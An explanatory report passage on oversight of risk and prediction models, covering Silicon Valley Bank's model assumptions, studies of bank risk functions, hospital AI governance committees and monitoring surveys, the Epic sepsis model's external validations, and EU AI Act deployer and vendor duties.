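Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. When start-ups raised large sums during the pandemic and deposited them, the bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In March 2023 customers tried to withdraw their deposits within about a day, and regulators closed the bank. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, published a review of the failure that April.

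The bank measured its exposure partly by economic value of equity, the present value of what it owns minus the present value of what it owes. It estimated how far this figure would fall if interest rates rose and set a limit on the fall. According to an internal supervisory report cited in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, the estimated fall exceeded that limit in the last quarter of 2021.

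The estimate depends heavily on how long the bank assumes depositors will leave their money there. Low-interest deposits become more valuable to a bank when market rates rise, because it keeps paying the old rate, and the gain is larger the longer customers stay. In April 2022 the bank changed its model to assume depositors would stay longer.

A hypothetical bank illustrates the effect of such a change. It has $100 billion in bonds with a duration of six years, so they lose about 6% of their value when rates rise by one percentage point. It owes depositors $90 billion and has $10 billion of equity.

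| Effect of a one-point rise in rates | Deposits with a duration of two years | Deposits with a duration of four years |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on bonds | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Gain on deposits | $1.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Fall in economic value of equity | $4.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Fall as a share of equity | 42% | 24% |

If the bank's limit is 30%, the new assumption ends the breach, even though the bank's bonds and deposits haven't changed.

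Silicon Valley Bank had some support for its change, including a consultant's study of its deposits. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* treats that support as poor, because the deposits were too new to have much of a history and rising rates usually make customers leave sooner. The bank also removed hedges that would have protected it against higher rates. According to the review quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the bank "changed its own risk-management assumptions to reduce how these risks were ...".

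A back-test would have given little timely warning here. A trading desk can check every evening whether its losses exceeded its VaR, but an assumption that deposits will stay for years can seem sound for months before failing in an afternoon. Someone had to challenge the assumption by argument, with enough standing to prevail over executives who wanted the breach gone.

From the end of April to the end of December 2022, the bank had no chief risk officer. The vacancy covered most of the period in which US interest rates rose fastest. It doesn't explain why the bank broke its limit, because the bank had already done so while the post was filled, and no evidence shows that a chief risk officer would have blocked the new assumption.

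The bank's weaknesses went well beyond one vacant post. On May 31, 2022, the Federal Reserve sent the bank three urgent findings, on its board, its risk-management program and its internal audit. Examiners found that internal audit, the third line of defense, had not properly covered the independent risk function, the second line. A finding on the bank's modeling of interest-rate risk followed on November 15, less than four months before the bank collapsed.

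Senior managers' pay at Silicon Valley Bank depended on short-term earnings and share returns and included no measure of risk. The Federal Reserve's review records one director's remark that controls always lag growth, and its *Executive Summary* says the bank's leaders did not fully appreciate its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve had an interest in blaming management, since its own examiners had rated that management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021. But the review also strongly criticized the examiners, and the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) similarly concluded that managers had pushed for growth without the controls to go with it.

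JPMorgan's reviewers were independent but gave way under pressure. Silicon Valley Bank barely had a working independent function, so its failure is weaker evidence of whether such a function can resist pressure.

### Do stronger risk functions go with smaller losses?

Both banks became famous because they lost money. When a validator talks a trading desk out of using a bad model, there is no public inquiry, so a collection of scandals makes review look worse than it is. Comparisons across many banks avoid this problem, but the available studies measure the standing of the whole risk function and do not isolate model review.

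The best-known comparison is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* by Ellul and Yerramilli (2010). They built an index from hand-collected information on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies organized their risk management. In the version published in the Journal of Finance in 2013, the index combines six variables: whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether that officer is a senior executive, whether the officer is among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's, how experienced the board's risk committee is, and how active it is. The index is a weighted average of the six, with weights chosen by principal component analysis to capture as much of their shared variation as possible.

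Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about twelve days. Banks that scored higher on the index before the 2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. The published abstract of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* extends the result to the years 1995 to 2010, when a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

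A cautious board may pay its chief risk officer well and also refuse risky loans, in which case the officer's standing reflects the board's caution and isn't what makes the bank safer. Ellul and Yerramilli addressed part of this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences between banks. They also used changes in the index at similar banks to predict changes at each bank, assuming that a bank copies its peers for reasons unrelated to its own appetite for risk. Neither step fully solves the problem, because a bank's culture can change, and a scare that leads a group of banks to promote their risk officers may also lead them to lend more carefully.

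The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the crisis, allowed a cleaner test. It required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that the law required to add a committee or an officer with banks that already had them, and banks a little above each threshold with banks a little below it.

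Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but the fall was not linked to having a risk committee or a chief risk officer. Having a risk committee made no detectable difference in either comparison. The first comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer slightly increased risk, and the second found no effect.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested only whether a bank had a chief risk officer and the committee, and they counted anyone with "risk" in an executive title as a chief risk officer. They could not tell from public filings whether the officer reported to the chief executive, as the law required. Under the earlier study's looser definitions, every bank already had a chief risk officer by 2008, so that study's results depend on differences in rank, pay and experience. A bank that appoints an officer only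 to satisfy the law may well choose one who causes no trouble. The later study's results also apply mainly to banks near the two thresholds, which are much smaller than JPMorgan.

Other research is just as mixed. Balasubramanyan and colleagues describe work by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that bank shares did better in 2007 and 2008 where the chief risk officer reported to the board of directors, but that having a risk committee made no difference. Hines and Peters studied financial institutions that had voluntarily set up risk committees and judged the effect largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks took on more risk, as measured by their use of derivatives, after hiring a chief risk officer. The researchers attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances.

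That last finding suggests that a weak reviewer can do harm. In January 2012 an approved model gave JPMorgan's traders room under their limit that they would not otherwise have had.

*Risk governance*, a later and more hopeful study of US bank holding companies, reports that formal board decisions about how much risk to accept are associated with better performance and significantly associated with tail risk. Banks that adopt such practices may differ from the rest in other ways, so the study has the same limitation as the index.

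On balance, the statistics are modest evidence that standing matters, and almost no evidence that creating a post or a committee is enough.

### Do the three lines blur responsibility?

Some critics blame the three lines themselves. When several groups check the same risk, each can assume another has caught the problem. JPMorgan's traders could point to an approved model, its reviewers to the promise of automation, and its senior managers to a VaR that was back within the limit. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards argued that the three lines had blurred responsibility and given banks a false sense of security.

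Arndorfer and Minto (2015) describe weaknesses in each of the first three lines in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which trains and advises bank supervisors. The first line is paid to take risks. The second often lacks independence from the business and may lack the skill to challenge it. Internal audit, the third line, can rest on a poor and subjective assessment of where the risks are. They proposed bank supervisors and external auditors as the fourth line. According to a summary on the RENFORCE Blog (2016), the main benefit is closer cooperation between these outsiders and the bank's own controllers.

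The diagnosis is better than the proposed remedy of adding a fourth line. If three groups can each leave a problem to the others, a fourth gives them one more group to rely on. A fourth line also does not help a second line that managers can overrule. Supervisors were already watching both JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank.

Defenders of the three lines reply that banks adopt the structure on paper but not in practice. Oliver Wyman's *Whose Line Is It Anyway?* (2015) blames half-hearted adoption for poor results. Oliver Wyman is a consultancy that advises banks on this subject, and its argument can excuse any failure, since defenders can always say afterward that a collapsed bank adopted the lines half-heartedly. To make the argument testable, they would need to specify in advance what full adoption requires. Rank, pay, expertise and the power to refuse would be reasonable criteria, and the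 first three overlap with Ellul and Yerramilli's index.

In its complaint, the British commission found that staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money, which helps the defenders' case. The finding fits JPMorgan, where reviewers were separate from the trading desk but separation was not enough. Separation can still help, because reviewers who worked for the desk would have been even easier to hurry.

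It is harder to say how a bank should supply the missing status. JPMorgan's directors decided that their risk committee should have to approve the hiring or firing of the chief risk officer and should have a say in that officer's pay. This protects an officer who wants to refuse a business unit, but in January 2012 the chief risk officer had personally approved the higher limit.

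## How well do hospital AI committees watch tools after launch?

JPMorgan's reviewers recognized a model's weakest point and approved the model anyway. Hospitals tend to fail at an earlier step, because in many of them nobody has gathered the evidence that would reveal a fault. Gathering it is usually at least partly a committee's job, and committees seem to spend most of their effort deciding which tools to approve.

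### From request to launch

A hospital AI committee decides which AI tools the hospital may use and on what terms. In *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) reviewed published frameworks for this work (35 according to the abstract, 29 according to the results section). The usual advice is to include data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and patient representatives. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance*, which draws on talks among ten healthcare organizations, also recommends safety and compliance staff. Such a committee is independent of any single department, although some members may come from the departments that want the tools.

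Suppose a ward requests a model that warns nurses when a patient is likely to deteriorate. At intake, the first step, the committee asks what problem the model would solve, what the nurses would do after a warning and how the vendor tested it. The hospital then tries the model on its own past records, because a model that worked well elsewhere may not work well there. Outside researchers found, for example, that a sepsis model used at hundreds of health systems did much worse than its vendor had reported.

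One reason is that patients deteriorate more often in some hospitals than in others. If the model catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't, then in a teaching hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, it gives 80 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so nearly half are correct. In a small hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 deteriorate, it gives 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones. The model is equally good at identifying which patients will deteriorate in both hospitals, but nurses in the small one get about six false alarms for each real one and may stop responding.

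The next step is silent evaluation, also called shadow deployment. The model runs on current patients, but the staff treating them don't see its output. This shows how many warnings the ward would get and how well the predictions match outcomes when no one has acted on the predictions. The committee then approves the tool, rejects it or asks for changes.

Guidance on monitoring after launch is less standardized. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centers, recommends that data scientists check each month whether the model is still accurate for every group of patients, that department heads track how often staff override it, and that quality officers track whether patients do better. A hospital that checks only accuracy can miss that nurses have begun to ignore the warnings. The guide also advises hospitals to decide before launch which results would lead them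 to take the tool offline. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't show what hospitals actually do.

### Designs at Duke, Stanford and elsewhere

Duke Health has one of the best-documented systems, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes its four phases: testing by developers on past data, a silent evaluation, a limited trial of the model's effect on care, and general use. Reviewers can halt a model at checkpoints. Hussein and colleagues report that Duke had 52 models in the system when it published its account.

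The checkpoints are clearer than the monitoring that follows them. *AEGIS*, a paper on a system that detects drift automatically, classifies Duke's monitoring as periodic human review and its drift-detection method as "not specified". The paper promotes an alternative, and Duke may do more than it has published.

Stanford Health Care puts more weight on usefulness. Its FURM (fair, useful and reliable models) assessments estimate before launch whether a tool would help patients, given how many staff are free to act on its output. *DEPLOYR* describes software that Stanford researchers built to run models silently inside the hospital's live record system and monitor them there. The software is for models that the hospital's own researchers made, whereas most hospitals get theirs from a vendor.

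In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, a third health system reported ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy across nine applications. The paper defines retirement as removing an application that is no longer needed, which it distinguishes from removal for errors or poor performance. It lists no removals of the second kind. That may be because none of the tools failed, but the tally is not evidence that the committee would have removed one that did.

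### One central committee or many existing ones

Two large health systems have made opposite choices about where to put AI oversight, as their leaders explain in *Avoiding Missteps*, the American Hospital Association's account of a conference panel. CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, relies on a 25-member committee drawn from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and the staff responsible for its mission. The committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. It also dropped the vendor of a tool that writes up doctors' visits because the vendor couldn't meet its terms on patient data.

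Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee instead of creating a separate AI committee. Below the board, mixed teams evaluate, approve and introduce tools within their own area, and aim to go from idea to decision in 30 days.

CommonSpirit's rejections are good evidence of influence at intake, by the same test that US bank regulators once suggested for validators, but they are little evidence of what happens after launch. If its committee met for two hours a month and took no new requests, it would have about five and a half minutes a year for each of the 260 AI tools CommonSpirit has in use. A committee of this kind can set rules and hear about problems, but other people have to monitor the tools.

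Intermountain's design brings AI to the attention of people with real power, who already oversee quality and finance. But the same team approves a tool and puts it into use, which gives the team a reason to defend its decision. The board committees could correct for this only if someone outside the team tells them what is going wrong. Neither system's leaders gave figures on how many tools they had withdrawn after launch or on harm to patients, so we can't tell from the panel which design works better.

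### What the surveys measure

US national figures come mostly from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospital information technology. Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed answers from 2,425 hospitals for 2023, as reported in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). They found that about 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had used their own data to evaluate their models for accuracy, and 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals that had built their own models tested more often than those that had bought them.

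The 2024 survey covered monitoring after launch, which the 2023 survey did not. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), reports that 58% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after launch. Including hospitals that did so for only a few models brings the share to 79%. Almost all the rest, 18%, answered "don't know", even though the survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT.

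Even the 58% is probably too high. Hospitals reported on themselves, and about half of those invited didn't respond. The question covered "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a single check a month after launch would count. It didn't cover what hospitals found or whether they changed anything.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analyzed the same 2024 answers with a broader definition of a hospital that uses predictive models. Under that definition, 53.3% of hospitals monitored most or all of their models, and 32.6% did none of the three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring) on most of them. The difference between 58% and 53.3% reflects the change in definition, not a decline in monitoring. Of the hospitals that did none of the checks on most models, 28% were already using generative AI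 in their patient record systems.

The 2024 survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating models, and hospitals could give several answers.

| Who is accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Share of hospitals using it, 2024 |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| Another committee, such as one for clinical decision support | 56% |
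| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

Three-quarters of hospitals listed more than one party for the same job, and a quarter listed four. Chang and colleagues compare this to the three lines of defense in finance, but that comparison is too generous because those lines have separate jobs.

Other surveys are smaller or come from firms with a commercial interest. In Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, 92% of organizations evaluated third-party AI tools before deployment, but it covered only 25 executives. In Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*, 70% of health system finance chiefs reported some kind of AI governance in 2025, up from 41% the year before, though having a process is a minimal standard. Vendors' statements deserve more caution. On the AHA panel, an executive of Amigo AI, which sells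 AI agents to health systems, argued that most governance frameworks overlook how an agent talks to patients. He may be right, but he offered no data, and his company would benefit if hospitals agreed.

### Why tools drop out of sight

At intake, a department needs the committee's approval to use a tool, so it prepares the documents and follows up with the members. After launch, nobody needs the committee's approval. Unless someone is assigned to report results to the committee, the tool stays in use and the committee moves on to the next request.

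*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a 2026 review, found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks stressed monitoring, so a lack of money is a more likely cause of the shortage of monitoring than a lack of advice. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) describes a July meeting of about 50 health executives, academics and sponsors. One leader there said that tools that move urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list had worked, but that each brought permanent training and compliance costs missing from the business case. According to Advisory Board (2025), a market research firm's survey of 182 hospital leaders found that the median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its IT quality or safety budget on AI governance and safety.

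Committees also lack data. To judge the deterioration model, a hospital has to link each warning to what the nurses did and what happened to the patient. This is harder when the model works, because if a nurse responds to a warning and the patient stays well, the record of a warning with no deterioration looks like a false alarm. Silent evaluation avoids this problem because staff don't see the warnings. A hospital that retrained the model on records from after launch could teach it to stop warning about patients like those it had helped. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of research on deployed clinical AI, describes a study in which monitoring that accounted for the effect of nurses' responses could avoid harmful retraining.

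Some tools never reach the committee. A payroll system, for example, may gain an AI feature under a contract the hospital signed years ago. Jennifer McCaney of UCLA Health told the July meeting that nearly every product a health system buys will soon contain an AI model that the vendor updates on its own schedule. She thinks no health system can monitor all of these models.

The 2024 hospital survey didn't cover who can stop a tool. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance*, from the same guide for academic medical centers, recommends a committee with the power to end a tool's use without the agreement of the department that proposed it. A committee without that power can only persuade, which gets harder once a ward has arranged its work around the tool. Part-time membership probably makes these problems worse, since a surgeon who gives the committee two hours a month can't follow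 a dashboard every week. None of these surveys measured its effect, though.

A committee can also have a conflict of interest. IHI would let it choose which uses of AI to pursue first, but Duke-Margolis (2024), a paper from Duke University's health policy institute, advises hospitals to keep AI strategy separate from governance and leave strategy to executives. That separation matters most after launch, because a committee that has promoted a tool as a priority will find it harder to report that the tool has failed.

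Duke-Margolis's paper on patient safety (2026) calls for clear ownership of a tool's risks for as long as the tool is in use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* offers some support for this, reporting that monitoring was easier to act on when it came with an owner, a way to raise problems and a set of corrective steps.

### What committees do well

The first argument for committees is their members' clinical knowledge. Intermountain's chief executive, Rob Allen, told the AHA panel about a tool that summarizes patient records. A nurse had noted that housekeeping was preparing a room, and the tool reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". An automatic check might well pass that sentence because it is fluent, but anyone who has worked on a ward would notice the error. Clinicians can also explain data that puzzles a data scientist, such as nurses dismissing a warning every evening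 because it arrives during the change of shift.

Doctors may accept limits more readily from colleagues who treat patients than from an IT department, but even colleagues have limited influence. Nasim Eftekhari of City of Hope, a cancer center, said at the July meeting that telling physicians to give up a tool they like works only if the approved one is as good or better. When a moderator asked who would be tempted to use a favorite tool of their own at work if they could get away with it, almost everyone raised a hand.

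A mix of interests on a committee makes it somewhat harder for one group to control its decisions. Finance staff may like a documentation tool because it raises billing, and doctors may like it because it saves typing. A privacy officer has no stake in either benefit and can ask where the recordings go. Supporters of a bad tool have to persuade people with different reasons to object in order to win approval. This mix helps most when the committee has a decision to make, and much less with noticing that a model has become worse in routine use.

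### The Joint Commission's guidance

On September 17, 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and technology companies (CHAI, 2025). The guidance covers clinical tools and administrative ones, such as billing and scheduling software.

Under the guidance, a hospital should regularly test its tools after launch, compare their outputs with known values, follow relevant outcomes and make sure the data are up to date. It should have a dashboard and a process for reporting harm or repeated errors to its leaders and the vendor. Tools that influence treatment need more frequent checks than those that help with paperwork. Hospitals should also report AI-related safety events to an independent organization, without identifying themselves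 or their patients. One such organization is the patient safety group ECRI, which began accepting reports of AI errors in August 2026, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026).

Under guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI, the hospital is responsible for monitoring its AI tools. Its policies should identify who monitors each tool, one or more people with technical expertise should lead the work, and the board should get regular updates. The hospital may use a vendor's monitoring tools, but the two should discuss their responsibilities during contract negotiations. The guidance doesn't set a minimum level of performance or a fixed interval between checks. It also doesn't give anyone the authority to switch a tool off, so a hospital could follow it closely and still have nobody who can act on a bad result.

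The guidance isn't binding. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a December 2025 commentary by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen in the medical journal JAMA, noted that the Joint Commission had not made it part of accreditation, which hospitals need in order to bill insurers. The guidance may still matter in court, because judges ask whether a hospital took reasonable care, and guidance from a respected body can influence the answer. A doctor facing a lawsuit could also cite it to argue that checking the tool was the hospital's job.

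In June 2026, the Joint Commission followed with a voluntary certification program that assesses organizations but doesn't validate individual tools (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Days earlier, CHAI had released eight playbooks with more detailed advice, including one on managing outside vendors (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health network in New Jersey, announced that it was the first to earn the certificate. Its press release mentions ongoing monitoring but gives no results from it.

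The American College of Radiology has launched an accreditation program that examines how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, and it will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). It is too early to tell whether accredited hospitals catch failing tools sooner than others.

### Why smaller hospitals fare worse

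Chang and colleagues found large gaps between types of hospital in 2024. The table's second column covers all hospitals of each type, and the third covers only those that use predictive AI.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Monitors all or most models after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 62% |
| Critical access (under 25 beds and remote) | 50% | 47% |
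| Not critical access | 80% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 81% |

Belonging to a hospital system seems to matter more than size. Small hospitals reached 53%, not far below the 65% of large ones, while independent hospitals were well behind system members. A system can pay for one team and share it among its hospitals. Shared teams may also explain the high figure for for-profit hospitals, many of which belong to large chains, although one optimistic answer from a chain's head office could count for dozens of hospitals.

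Small hospitals have less money and fewer specialists. In the survey Advisory Board reported, they allocated 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budget to AI governance, compared with 6.8% at large systems. CHAI material published by CHCANYS, which represents community health centers in New York State, also lists small compliance teams and little bargaining power with vendors. Nong's team suggested that some hospitals may also skip local tests because they underestimate the harm, see no financial reward or believe that nobody requires the tests, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

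Small hospitals also have a statistical disadvantage that more money wouldn't remove. The small hospital in the earlier example has 20 deteriorating patients a year, and a sound model catches 80% of them, or about 16. Suppose a change in how the laboratory records its results cuts this to 60%, or about 12, and the hospital investigates whenever the model catches 12 or fewer in a year. A sound model would fall that low by chance in only 3% of years, so the rule causes few false alarms. But the damaged model would still catch 13 or more in 42% of years, and the hospital wouldn't investigate. If a hundred such hospitals pooled their records, they would see about 167 deteriorations a month. They would expect the model to catch 133 but find that it caught 100, a gap much too large to be chance. Pooling works best when the fault is in the model itself, since the combined total could hide a problem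 at one hospital.

Hussein and colleagues responded to the resource gap with a five-level scale, so that a small practice needn't copy a university hospital. An organization's weakest area determines its level, so one without live monitoring can't rise above level 2, however good its committee is at choosing tools. The rule fits the evidence on where hospitals are weak, but organizations score themselves, and nobody has yet shown that a higher level means safer patients. In an interview with Olsen (2026), *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, the Joint Commission's leaders also say that their certification suits small rural clinics.

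Palmieri and colleagues doubt that thousands of hospitals should each do this work. They note that state agencies license doctors, so hospitals don't have to test every doctor's competence from scratch, but no such agency exists for AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms, but the Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics fear that CHAI has so many industry members that it could entrench the biggest vendors. Catalonia has gone further toward a public system. *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches* describes evaluation there as a shared service that follows tools through routine use, though it is still at an early stage. A small American hospital has no equivalent, so it often has to trust what the vendor tells it.

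## How much of the job can be left to the vendor?

A hospital that can't afford to test a model may hope that the vendor will monitor it instead. The vendor built the model, employs people who understand it and hears from every customer. But it doesn't normally find out what happened to the patients, which limits how much of the monitoring it can do.

If several hospitals report in the same week that a model has stopped giving warnings, the vendor can suspect its latest update. The vendor also knows what data it trained the model on and what it plans to change next month. Only the hospital knows that its laboratory has new machines, or that a patient the model rated as safe has died. Somebody has to combine what the vendor and the hospital know, but the vendor's trade secrets and the hospital's duty of confidentiality make this harder.

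Many buyers simply trust the vendor. Ten of the fifteen professionals who spoke to McCormack and colleagues complained of having to put blind faith in other companies' compliance.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of hospital record systems, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and each hospital picks the score that triggers an alert.

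Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They went back over 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and compared the model's scores with what happened. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan researchers got 0.63.

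The researchers also calculated what would happen if the hospital set the alert at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range. The model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and 843 of those involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 cases, or 67%. About seven in eight alerts were false. Doctors had already recognized many of the cases the model caught, so the researchers separately counted the septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 of them, which means staff would have had to examine 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

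Much of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers relied on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A model built this way can get good results by detecting treatment that a doctor has already started. The Michigan team excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, thought Epic's definition had little clinical meaning, though he didn't accuse the company of miscalculating.

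According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic disputed the findings, arguing that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold, suitable for a rapid response team, and that each health system has to tune the threshold for its own staff. That is a fair answer to the complaint about false alarms, but it doesn't explain the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed even more patients.

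Epic had better evidence from MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that MetroHealth's emergency staff had given septic patients antibiotics almost an hour sooner. MetroHealth sent the warnings to pharmacists as well as to the clinicians treating the patient, so some of the improvement probably came from how the hospital organized its response. Even a mediocre model can help if a hospital has a good routine for responding to its warnings.

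A customer exposed the problem about three years after the launch. Unlike most customers, it had its own researchers and could link the model's scores to patient outcomes. In a follow-up study of nine hospitals, the model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic's published range came from three sites, too few for a new customer to know what to expect.

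### What the second version fixed

Epic released a new version in August 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had begun the work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out. The new version used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that Epic said hadn't existed when it developed the first model. The definition dates from 2016, two years before the first model's release. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it, which STAT (2022) called a major policy shift.

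The largest test of the new version came three and a half years later. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model to their own records. The old version ran silently on the same patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, while the new version's ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher at every site. This time, the results supported Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86.

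| Health system | AUC of the new version | Score at which it catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The third column shows why a vendor can't choose one alert threshold for every hospital. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases. If Emory had copied Michigan's 14, its nurses would have faced many more false alarms. The new version also can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the definition of sepsis within that hour and without a count, so the researchers had to exclude those patients.

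A model's reported performance also depends on how it is measured. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the untuned version silently over 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they used the highest relevant score from each stay, the usual method, the AUC was 0.86. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, it fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. They then simulated muting the alert for eight hours after it went off, a common way to spare staff. The AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later, useful ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.86 to a hospital whose nurses would see performance closer to 0.53.

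Some of Epic's figures were close to what outside studies found. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 outside studies of the company's models. Epic's deterioration index scored 0.79, compared with 0.80 at the company's own sites. Its end-of-life model scored 0.76, compared with Epic's figure of 0.89, and its original sepsis model scored 0.65. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies concerned first-generation models and that it too recommends local validation.

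A vendor can repair a model, but the repair may not reach patients because customers can keep using the old version. By Epic's own count, reported in Wong, Currey and colleagues' paper, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using its new sepsis model by August 2025, but more than 100 organizations were still using the first-generation model.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the work by law. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people for credit, sort job applicants or form part of a medical device. The bank chatbot that misstates a fee would probably not count as high-risk.

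Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and suspend use, which comes close to a legal duty to exercise stop authority.

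Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyze data on how its system performs for as long as the system is in use. Much of this data must come from deployers. Under Article 73, the vendor must report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for most other cases. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. If a clerk stopped a hiring system just before it rejected a thousand qualified people, the vendor would not have to report it.

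The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 by amending the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the new dates.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26: oversight, monitoring, suspension | Deployer | December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring; August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
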